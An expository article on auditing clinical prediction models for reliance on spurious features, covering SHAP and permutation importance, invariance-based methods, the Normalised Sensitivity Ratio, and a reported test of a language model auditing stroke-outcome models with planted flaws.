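Start by knowing nothing about the patient, so that the best guess at the model's output is its average prediction. Then reveal the patient's features one at a time and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came earlier, so average it over every possible order. The result for feature i is

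$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all features, S is a set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The SHAP values for a patient add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average one. If the average predicted risk is 20% and the patient's is 35%, the values add up to 15 percentage points. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset, of which there are more than 33 million with 25 features, so software usually samples them or uses a faster method for a particular type of model.

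For a linear model with unrelated features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For a patient with x1 = x2 = 2, both models predict 2. Applying the linear formula to model A gives 2 for severity and 0 for the triage code, while applying it to model B gives 1 for each.

But severity and the triage code are closely related, and the formula leaves open what the model should receive for a feature that hasn't been revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two main answers:

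$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from random patients, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version uses only values that fit the known ones, so a severely ill patient gets a severe triage code. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and then, to make it easier to compute, approximated it by assuming independence, which amounts to using the marginal version. "SHAP values" reported for the same patient can therefore measure different things, depending on which version was used.

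SHAP values also don't measure whether a prediction is right. A shortcut that makes the prediction for a patient worse can have the same SHAP value as one that improves it. Vlontzos and colleagues note that both SHAP and permutation importance usually describe one environment at a time. Measuring how reliance varies between environments requires a separate comparison.

### Impossible inputs

Shuffling the triage code produces records unlike any in model B's training data, such as a dying patient with the code for a sprained ankle. Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that this makes permutation results highly misleading when features depend on each other, and they later developed the argument with Zhou. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained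 no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how its learning method extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with simulated data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases, then shuffled each feature. The two correlated features ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear models, the same method ranked all the features correctly.

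The cause is easiest to see in a random forest. Each tree divides the training cases into boxes and predicts the average outcome in each box. Suppose the outcome depends only on x1, and x2 closely follows x1. Shuffling x2 can create a record with a high x1 and a low x2, far from all the training cases. Some trees group this record with cases where both features are high, and others with cases where both are low. Shuffling x2 therefore changes the forest's prediction, even though x2 has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks have a different problem. Their predictions far from the training data vary a great deal from one trained network to the next.

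SHAP values can be absurd even when a model predicts well. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a regression with terms for every pair of features on 506 records of house prices in Boston. It explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. For one house, worth 8.8 and predicted at 6.0 (the average was 22.5), the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448. To compute it, the software had filled in tax rates and other feature values that never occur together, and one of the resulting predictions for this house was about −1,000. The extrapolation problem was much smaller for a random forest trained on the same records.

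Whether this counts against permutation depends on what the auditor wants to know. Hooker and Mentch judged the scores against the process that generated the data, and by that standard the forest's score for x2 is misleading. But a reliance audit is about the model, and the forest does respond to x2 when the two features disagree. If patients at the partner hospital have such combinations of values, the forest will make errors on them, and the shuffle will have revealed that risk.

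The auditor needs to separate combinations of feature values that are rare at the home hospital from those that occur nowhere. Mildly ill patients admitted on a Saturday are uncommon there but ordinary at a partner hospital with a different triage policy, so the model's behaviour on them matters a lot. The auditor can ignore its behaviour on pregnant men. Plain shuffling produces both kinds of combination, and a large importance score doesn't show which kind caused it.

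### Conditional replacement and what it hides

The usual remedy is to draw the new value from patients who resemble the one being changed. Fisher and colleagues' conditional model reliance swaps a feature's values between two patients only if they match on all the other features. Exact matches are rare once there are more than a few features. An alternative is to predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the residual, the part the prediction missed. This can still produce values outside the real range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a standard bell-shaped scale and convert it back afterwards. In the Boston regression, this cut the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72.

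The price is that a feature loses importance just because other features predict it. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with coefficient β_j for feature j, the expected scores with squared error are approximately

$$I_j^{\text{marg}} = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j), \qquad I_j^{\text{cond}} = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

The conditional score counts only the variation in a feature that remains once the other features are known. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate its true value for two features in a simulation that Hooker and Mentch designed. Each feature's conditional importance is 0.1667 when the two are independent and 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9, although its weight in the formula is 1 in both cases.

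Conditional replacement misses model B's reliance on the triage code. Severity nearly determines the code at the home hospital, so the replacement for a patient's code is nearly the same as the original. B's error barely changes and the audit finds no reliance on the code, but B then fails at the partner. The table shows the results of each kind of query for both models, again using a patient with x1 = x2 = 2 for the SHAP values.

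| Query or test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error after shuffling the triage code | 0 | 0.5 |
| Increase in error after conditional replacement of the code | 0 | about 0 |
| Increase in error after shuffling code and severity together | 2 | about 2 |
| Marginal SHAP value of the code | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP value of the code | about 1 | about 1 |
| Error at a site where code and severity are unrelated | 0 | 0.5 |

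Only the marginal queries distinguish the models. A and B make the same predictions for every combination of values found at the home hospital, so any test that stays within those combinations, not just these conditional methods, must give them the same result. To find out which model the hospital has, the auditor must use inputs that are unusual there.

The conditional SHAP values also err in the other direction by crediting model A with using a triage code that it ignores. The code gets credit because it indicates the severity, which changes the prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which wasn't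 an input, while marginal SHAP values gave it none. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives an example with exact values, in which a feature absent from the model's formula has a conditional importance of 1.28 and a marginal importance of 0.

Chen and colleagues argue that the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP suit different purposes. In a model of loan defaults, they changed applicants' features to average values, starting with the features that had the highest SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking, so that ranking is more useful to someone who was refused a loan because of the model's prediction. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. That ranking is more useful to a biologist who wants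 to find the genes that affect the response, regardless of which correlated genes a particular model uses.

A reliance audit resembles the loan case, so marginal replacement is the better default. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) makes the same choice and examines conditional replacement separately. It is worth computing both scores. If a feature's marginal score is high and its conditional score is low, either the feature is like B's triage code or the high score comes from extreme extrapolation, as with the Boston tax rate. The auditor can then check whether the new site has patients with the combinations of values that caused the high score. Neither score shows whether the feature is spurious. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for these measures, notes that a feature's importance doesn't imply that it has a causal effect on the outcome.

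### A blinded test with planted flaws

In all these methods, a person chooses the features and interprets the scores. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could do the whole audit through queries. In November 2026, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in some of these models.

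The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model on the 25 facts recorded when a patient joined. They did this once for death within six months and once for death or dependency, using only patients who joined up to March 1995. That gave eight clean models, all with an AUROC of about 0.79 in later patients. From each clean model they made three flawed copies by adding something to its output. The outputs were log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), a scale on which subtracting 1 turns a risk of 50% into one of 27%. The flaws were:

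- An under-predicted subgroup: they subtracted 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their field of vision.
- A reversed risk factor: they flipped the effect of something known to worsen the outlook, so that in one model older patients had a lower predicted risk of death.
- An implausible step: they added or subtracted 1 above some cut-off, for example for everyone over 69.

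GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could write code and send the model any inputs, but received only predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. A program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same three kinds of problem, but didn't mention that anyone had planted one. The test doesn't show how either would do with a kind of flaw that nobody had specified in advance.

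The false alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems in all, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. Of these, 655 (60%) failed. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to change the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25, and a supposedly reversed risk factor had to have a reversed effect on average. Liu and Yang then looked at why the reports had failed:

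| Reports that failed the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

So most of the failed reports described something real. Nearly all of the small effects were steps in the tree-based models, which produce steps by construction, and the median size was 0.15. An eighth of these steps were smaller than 0.05, which would hardly matter. The 164 reports whose effects the program couldn't find may hold only for particular patients GPT-6 Astra made up for its queries. If so, they are a version of the problem with pregnant men.

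In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. But an auditor doesn't know beforehand whether a model has a serious flaw, and GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of them. An auditor therefore has to test each item on the model, which requires only more queries.

Liu and Yang also asked for a surrogate, a formula that reproduces the audited model's predictions. On average, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds (an R-squared of 0.976), compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula fitted by a standard method. The surrogates were least accurate for the neural networks, at 94.1%. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the simpler formula, so a doctor couldn't understand one by reading it.

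These results probably overstate how well such an audit would find shortcuts. Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs instead of having the models learn them from shifted data. Most of the flaws were large, and many contradicted medical knowledge, which made them recognisable as faults. A learned shortcut can look reasonable, for example if the readmission model predicted a somewhat higher risk for Saturday patients.

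In the last part of the test, Liu and Yang checked whether the models' surprising patterns are true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships from the eight clean models that went beyond the established risk factors, and Liu and Yang tested each one in patients who joined the trial from April 1995 on. A relationship held if it had the stated direction after adjustment for the other inputs and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They compared the list with relationships from a regression scan (a program that searches the training data for the strongest patterns), with the strongest interactions in the models, and with random pairs of inputs. The last column covers only relationships that had passed the same test in the training data.

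| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, of those that passed in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The 28% for the scan isn't directly comparable with the 11% for GPT-6 Astra, because the scan's shorter list contained only its strongest candidates. Among the candidates that passed the check on the training data, the two rates were nearly the same. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship once, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had already found 16 of them. Most of the unexpected patterns in these models were therefore probably noise, even though the surrogates described the models accurately. The later patients came from the same trial as the earlier ones, so a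 relationship that held among them could still fail at a hospital with different patients or routines.

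## Comparing reliance across sites

Shuffling a feature's values in one hospital's data shows how much a model relies on that feature there, but not whether the feature's link to the outcome would hold at another hospital. Data from several hospitals can help, because a causal feature's link to the outcome should be the same at all of them, a property researchers call invariance. A link that arose from one hospital's routine should change when the routine does.

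*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows as an example. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but it varies, which is a sign that it won't hold everywhere. Pooling and shuffling the pictures, as is usual before training, loses that information.

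### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test. For a set S of features, they ask whether the outcome has the same distribution, given those features, in every pair of environments e and e′:

$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S)$$

The set of all direct causes passes the test as long as no environment changes how the causes produce the outcome and no hidden variable interferes. The features can have any distribution in each environment. The procedure tests every possible set and keeps only the features that belong to all the sets that pass.

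The readmission example, where only the home hospital admits sicker patients at weekends, is small enough to do by hand. If the records include severity, there are four sets to test:

| Features in the set | Readmission at the home hospital | Readmission at the partner | Same at both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 18% | No |
| Day | 34% at weekends, 18% on weekdays | 18% on any day | No |
| Severity | 50% if severe, 10% if not | 50% if severe, 10% if not | Yes |
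| Severity and day | 50% if severe, 10% if not, on any day | 50% if severe, 10% if not, on any day | Yes |

Severity is in both sets that pass, but the day is in only one, so the procedure includes severity in its list of causes and omits the day.

If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95%, every feature the method selects is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes passes the test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no feature outside it can belong to every passing set. But the list of selected features may be short or empty. With a single environment it is empty, since even the set with no features passes.

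The table also shows that a set can pass while containing a feature that isn't a cause. Patel (2026) showed in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that a set passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes and none of the outcome's consequences, so the direct causes are the smallest invariant set but seldom the only one. This result requires some environments that disturb the causes and some that disturb the path from the outcome to its consequences.

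The tests can also fail. Patel tried two natural designs on simulated data, and they rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The guarantee does not hold with such a test, because it depends on the true set passing.

The method has further problems for an auditor. It needs outcomes from every site, and the number of feature sets to test doubles with each added feature, so the 46 features in Nastl and Hardt's readmission data would give about 70 trillion sets. If the records leave out severity, neither of the two remaining sets in the table passes, and the method can't identify any cause. Most importantly, the method never examines the deployed model, so even if it shows that the link between day and readmission is unstable, a hospital would still have to find out whether its model uses the day.

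### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of features makes little sense for images, where the inputs are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues instead changed how a neural network learns its own features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for internal features on top of which the same final step is the best one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the usual training error:

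$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^{e}(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here Φ is the model, R^e is its error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. The penalty is zero if this rescaling wouldn't reduce the error in any environment.

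Their smallest example has a cause X1 and a consequence X2 of the outcome:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The best prediction from both features gives X2 a weight of 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. A regression on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 1 in both cases. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely mostly on X2, because X2 predicts better, and would then fail wherever X2 arises differently. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of digits so that colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. An ordinary network did worse than chance on the test images. A network trained with IRM did worse than the ordinary one in training but better in the test.

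Later results for invariant risk minimization (IRM) were less encouraging. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that a model can almost satisfy IRM's penalty and still behave like an ordinary model in environments far from the training ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can fail to capture the invariance it is meant to find. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but a hidden cause differed between environments. Both ordinary regression and IRM learned that the outcome falls as the feature rises. On the tabular tasks Nastl and Hardt studied, IRM typically did no better than standard methods restricted to causal features.

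Features that people call causal aren't always the stable ones. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of Nastl and Hardt's datasets. The link to the outcome changed most for many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables were interfering. Auditors should keep this in mind when they judge a method by whether it recovers expert labels.

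### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

Neither method examines a finished model. In July 2026, Vlontzos and colleagues proposed a measure that does, the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR). For one feature, the auditor does the following:

1. Choose a reference site.
2. At another site, take a patient's record and replace the feature with its value from a random patient at the reference site. Leave everything else in the record alone.
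3. Run the model on both versions and note the absolute change in its output.
4. Average this change over the site's patients and over many random replacements.
5. Do the same at every other site except the reference.
6. Divide the variance of the site averages by the square of their mean.

In symbols, with r for the reference site and j for the feature,

$$\text{CSR}_j(e,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x_{-j}, x'_j) - f(x)|\,\big], \qquad \text{NSR}_j = \frac{\text{Var}_{e\neq r}\big[\text{CSR}_j(e,r)\big]}{\text{Mean}_{e\neq r}\big[\text{CSR}_j(e,r)\big]^2}$$

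The record x comes from site e and the replacement value x′ from site r. The model's response to a causal feature should be about the same size at every site, giving a ratio near 0, while its response to a spurious feature should vary from site to site. The calculation doesn't require outcomes, and it took under three minutes for a random forest with 50 replacements per record and about 17,000 records.

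Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio works under a particular linear model of the data. Let C be the causal features and S the spurious ones:

$$X_C \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_C, \Sigma_C), \qquad X_S = \Gamma X_C + \beta_e + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = w_C^{\top} X_C + \text{noise}$$

The matrix Γ lets the spurious features correlate with the causal ones. The offset β_e is the only thing that differs between sites, and it moves all the spurious features by the same amount. The theorem says that for a linear predictor with non-zero weights, the NSR is exactly 0 for every causal feature and above 0 for every spurious one. It requires three conditions:

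- The causal features produce the outcome in the same way at every site.
- There are at least three sites, and the others are not all equally far from the reference in their offsets.
- The model gives the causal features some weight, and those features vary between patients.

The fourth assumption is much stronger. The first equation has no e in it, which means the causal features must have the same distribution at every site. Invariant causal prediction does not require this, and real hospitals rarely satisfy it, since their patients differ in age and in how ill they are. Arjovsky and colleagues warned against such a requirement in 2019. In their example with X1 and X2, the true cause has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that requires identical distributions would reject it. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and intend the NSR for cases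 where the sites differ mainly in equipment or laboratory batches.

### Three worked cases

For a linear model, replacing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times the difference between the two values. The average change is therefore

$$\text{CSR}_j(e,r) = |w_j|\,\delta_j(e,r)$$

where δ is the average distance between a random value at site e and a random value at the reference site. If the feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 at both sites, and its means are a apart, then

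$$\delta(a) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/4} + a\,\operatorname{erf}(a/2)$$

The standard function erf rises from 0 towards 1. The formula gives 1.13 when the means are equal (two random patients differ even then), 1.40 when they are 1 apart and 2.10 when they are 2 apart.

Suppose three hospitals use a model with a weight of 1 on each of three features. The first feature is an artefact of the blood analyser, and the hospitals' machines have offsets of 0, 1 and 2. With the first hospital as the reference, the average changes at the other two are 1.40 and 2.10. Their mean is 1.75 and their variance is 0.123, so the NSR is 0.123/1.75², or 0.040. This variance divides by two, the number of non-reference sites. Dividing by one less would double the NSR, so an auditor should say which version a threshold refers to. The feature is spurious and its NSR is above 0, consistent with the theorem.

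The second feature is another artefact, with offsets of 0, 1 and −1. The two hospitals other than the reference are both at a distance of 1 from it, both average changes are 1.40, and the NSR is exactly 0. The third feature, severity of illness, is a real cause of readmission. It averages 0, 1 and 2 at the three hospitals because they treat different patients.

| Feature | Averages at the three sites | Mean output changes | NSR | Result |
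|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious artefact | 0, 1, 2 | 1.40 and 2.10 | 0.040 | Correct |
| Spurious artefact | 0, 1, −1 | 1.40 and 1.40 | 0 | Miss |
| Severity of illness | 0, 1, 2 | 1.40 and 2.10 | 0.040 | False alarm |

The auditor can fix this miss by making the second hospital the reference, which changes the distances to 1 and 2 and brings the ratio back to 0.040. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying each site as the reference and taking the highest ratio. With three or more sites whose averages differ at all, at least one reference must give unequal distances, because three separate points on a line can't all be equally far from each other. However, taking the highest of several ratios makes it more likely that sampling noise will produce a large value.

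Changing the reference does not remove the false alarm. Severity and the first artefact have the same distributions at all three sites, so they get the same ratio every time.

### What cancels out of the ratio

The weight in the formula for the average change appears squared in both the variance and the squared mean, so it cancels:

$$\text{NSR}_j = \frac{w_j^2\,\text{Var}_e[\delta_j]}{w_j^2\,\text{Mean}_e[\delta_j]^2} = \frac{\text{Var}_e[\delta_j]}{\text{Mean}_e[\delta_j]^2}$$

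Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method can detect a spurious feature even if the model gives it a small weight. But it means that for a linear model, the ratio depends only on how the feature is distributed at each site. A model that changes its prediction by 10 percentage points because of the analyser artefact gets the same NSR for it as a model that changes its prediction by a thousandth of a point. An auditor could compute the number without having the model at all. (If the weight is exactly 0, the ratio is 0/0 and has no value.)

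So for linear models, the NSR measures shifts in the inputs, not reliance. To test its significance, the auditor shuffles the site labels many times and checks whether the real ratio is unusually high. For a linear model, this amounts to testing whether the feature has the same distribution at every site.

The formula also omits the outcome, so the method can miss a second kind of shortcut, such as the day of admission in the paper's opening example. Suppose two sevenths of admissions fall on a weekend at every hospital. The replacement then changes weekend to weekday, or the reverse, for about 41% of patients at each site. The average changes are equal, so a linear model's NSR for the day is 0, even though the day's link with severity has disappeared at the partner. The ratio would reveal this shortcut only if the hospitals also differed in the share of patients they admit at weekends. The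 triage code from the previous section is an even worse case. At a hospital that numbers its codes in the opposite direction, the code has the same mean and variance as before, so its NSR is 0 while model B's error is at its highest.

This proof doesn't cover nonlinear models. For them, the ratio does depend on the model, which can add false alarms. Suppose the model's output is the product of two independent features, one causal and one spurious. The causal feature has the same distribution at every site, while the spurious feature has averages of 0, 1 and 2 across the sites. Replacing the causal feature then changes the output more at sites where the spurious feature is larger. As a result, the causal feature gets an NSR of about 0.071, even though it satisfies the theorem's strong assumption.

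### Failure rates and simulations

Vlontzos and colleagues also show how the ratio fails when their assumptions about the shifts don't hold. With two sites, the ratio is always 0, because setting the reference aside leaves only one average, and a single number has no variance. The ratio is also 0 when the distances from the reference are equal, however large the shifts are.

Shifts become gradually harder to detect as they weaken. When the offsets are small compared with the differences between patients, the NSR falls with the fourth power of the offsets. In the first worked case, halving the offsets to 0, 0.5 and 1 reduces the NSR from 0.040 to 0.006, and halving them again reduces it to 0.0005. In simulations with five sites and 2,000 cases per site, sampling noise alone produced values of about 0.001, so the smallest of these shifts would be indistinguishable from noise.

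The last problem is that most measurements mix causal and spurious information. A blood test result, for example, reflects both the patient's condition and the analyser's calibration. If a share α of a feature is causal, the ratio falls with the fourth power of 1 − α as α approaches 1. Vlontzos and colleagues give the example of a half-causal feature, whose ratio would be a sixteenth of a purely spurious feature's. Their simulations suggest a gentler decline over most of the range, with a power of about 2.6, which would make the half-causal feature's ratio roughly a sixth of the purely spurious one's.

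In the simulations, AUROC is the probability that a random spurious feature has a higher NSR than a random causal one. The following results use 5,000 cases per site and the first site as the reference:

| Number of sites | Pattern of offsets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 1, −0.4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.00 |

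These results match the theory closely, and breaking one symmetry is enough to turn failure into a perfect score. With ten sites, all five types of model (two linear, two tree-based and one neural network) had an AUROC of at least 0.992.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence about reliance than they look. In the simulated data, the outcome depends only on the causal features. A linear model given those features gains nothing from the spurious ones, so with thousands of cases it gives them weights close to 0. The NSR therefore separated causal from spurious features perfectly in models that hardly used the spurious ones. With random forests, Vlontzos and colleagues had to limit the depth of the trees and the choice of features at each split so that the trees would also use the spurious features.

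They also compared the NSR with simplified versions of the two older methods, which score one feature at a time. With offsets of 1, −1 and 0 and the third site as the reference, the NSR had an AUROC of 0.47 and the IRM score 1.00. With offsets of −1, 1 and 1, the NSR had 1.00 and the IRM score 0.87, although in theory it should have detected nothing. They conclude that the methods complement each other. However, both the NSR's miss and the IRM score's theoretical miss depend on the setup. The NSR would succeed in the first case with a different reference site. The IRM score depends on the squares of the offsets, which are all 1 in the second case. If the feature were measured from a different zero point, making the offsets 0, 2 and 2, the squares would differ and the score would detect the feature.

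### Bicycles and wine

Vlontzos and colleagues tested the NSR on two public datasets where the causes are not known by construction, so they used domain knowledge to label features as causal or spurious. The first dataset contains 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-hire scheme in Washington. They divided it by month into five environments and labelled eight features as causal (including temperature, humidity and the hour) and four as spurious (season, month, weekday and year). The second contains 6,497 wines with quality ratings, and they labelled six features as causal and five as spurious.

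Precision here is the share of truly causal features among the seven that look most causal. The last row shows the average precision of a random ranking.

| Method | Bicycles: precision | Bicycles: AUROC | Wine: precision | Wine: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR with a linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| NSR with SHAP values | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| NSR with permutation importance | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
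| Combined ranking | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Random ranking | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The AUROCs range from 0.44 to 0.69, far below the 1.00 in the simulations. The paper describes the best bicycle result as six of the eight causal features in the top seven, which would be a precision of 0.86. But the reported precision is 0.75 (an average over four types of shift), which corresponds to 5.25 correct features. A random choice would average 4.67, a precision of 0.67. The paper's comparison method, which ranks features by their weights in a sparse linear regression, did worse than chance, with a precision of 0.58.

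The bicycle data also don't satisfy the theorem's strong assumption. Temperature is labelled causal, but its average shifts by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between environments, as expected when the environments are groups of months. Vlontzos and colleagues say the data satisfy the assumption because the hour and the working-day indicator have stable distributions. By the logic of the proof, temperature should look spurious, while weekday, which is labelled spurious, should look causal because any few months contain about as many Mondays as Tuesdays.

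The wine environments raise a different doubt because Vlontzos and colleagues formed them by splitting red and white wines into five groups by density. Density depends on alcohol and sugar, so the split changes the distribution of both. Arjovsky and colleagues caution that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance being sought. The groups were also small, at 425 to 1,872 wines each, and Vlontzos and colleagues recommend the linear version of the NSR for groups of under about 1,000.

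The permutation version, which did best on bicycles, used a separate random forest for each environment, so its score does not measure how well it would audit one finished model. The SHAP version's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58 when the forests were allowed to overfit their own environments.

Vlontzos and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the method applies by testing whether the averages of the supposedly causal features are stable across sites. But this requires the auditor to know which features are causal, which is what the NSR was meant to reveal. The method is more reliable if the auditor knows from outside the data that the patients are alike, for example because one hospital assigns them at random to three scanners. If a feature then differs between the scanners, the equipment must be the cause.

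### Adding a measure of reliance

Computing the NSR also gives an auditor a measure of reliance, the mean output change that the formula divides by. For a linear model, this mean scales with the size of the feature's weight. In the first worked case, it is 1.75 for a model with a weight of 1 on the analyser artefact and 0.0175 for a model with a weight of 0.01, although both have an NSR of 0.040. A feature with a high ratio and a tiny mean has shifted between sites but barely affects the model's output. If both are high, the feature is worth investigating. It may be a shortcut or a causal feature whose distribution differs between hospitals, and the auditor needs outcomes from the sites or knowledge of how the data arose to tell which.

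*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) combines the two measurements in another way. The method computes a fixed model's SHAP values for old and new data, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its features in the same way on both. A feature that the model doesn't use has a SHAP value of 0 however much it shifts, so this method doesn't flag the shift, although a test on the inputs alone would.

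The method can also detect changes that testing each input separately would miss. Mougan and colleagues simulated two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while each kept its own distribution. Separate tests on each input detected no significant change in 50,000 cases (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). Tests on the SHAP values of a model that had learned the product of the two features detected the change, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

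A change in how a model uses its inputs doesn't show that its predictions have become worse. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined this with two X-ray models trained on NIH images and left unchanged. They used heat maps to mark which parts of an image influenced a prediction, measured how strongly the marked areas concentrated on the chest, and compared NIH images with images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

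The maps changed between hospitals, but the changes did not track accuracy. The first model, a convolutional network, had maps that were less concentrated on the chest in Hanoi for four of ten findings and more concentrated for none. Yet its average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably in part because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. The second model, a vision transformer, had maps that were more concentrated on the chest at Stanford overall, but its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.803. For the convolutional network, the relation between the maps and individual errors also reversed. At NIH, among predictions made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi correct predictions tended to have more concentrated maps. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector at NIH that took the maps into account, but in Hanoi it did worse than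 one that used only the model's confidence.

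## Testing a suspected shortcut by reversing its association with the outcome

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature, such as the device that made a recording, can use data from a single hospital to measure how many more mistakes the model would make if that feature's link to the diagnosis changed. Without changing the model or the records, the auditor gives some records more weight than others until the device that was associated with illness is associated with health. A model that relies on the device should then perform worse. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio and Explanation Shift can't measure this effect because they don't use outcomes.

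### Working out the weights

Suppose a hospital has 100 recordings with known diagnoses:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Device A | 40 | 10 |
| Device B | 10 | 40 |

Reversing the association means counting the 40 sick patients on device A as 10 records and the 10 healthy ones as 40. Each sick patient therefore gets a weight of 10/40, or 0.25, and each healthy one a weight of 40/10, or 4. The same calculation for device B gives its healthy patients a weight of 0.25 and its sick ones a weight of 4. Across both devices, 80 records have a weight of 0.25 and 20 have a weight of 4, so the weights still add up to 100. Sick patients still have half of the total weight, and so does each device. A drop in performance therefore can't come from a change in how common the illness is or how often the hospital uses each device.

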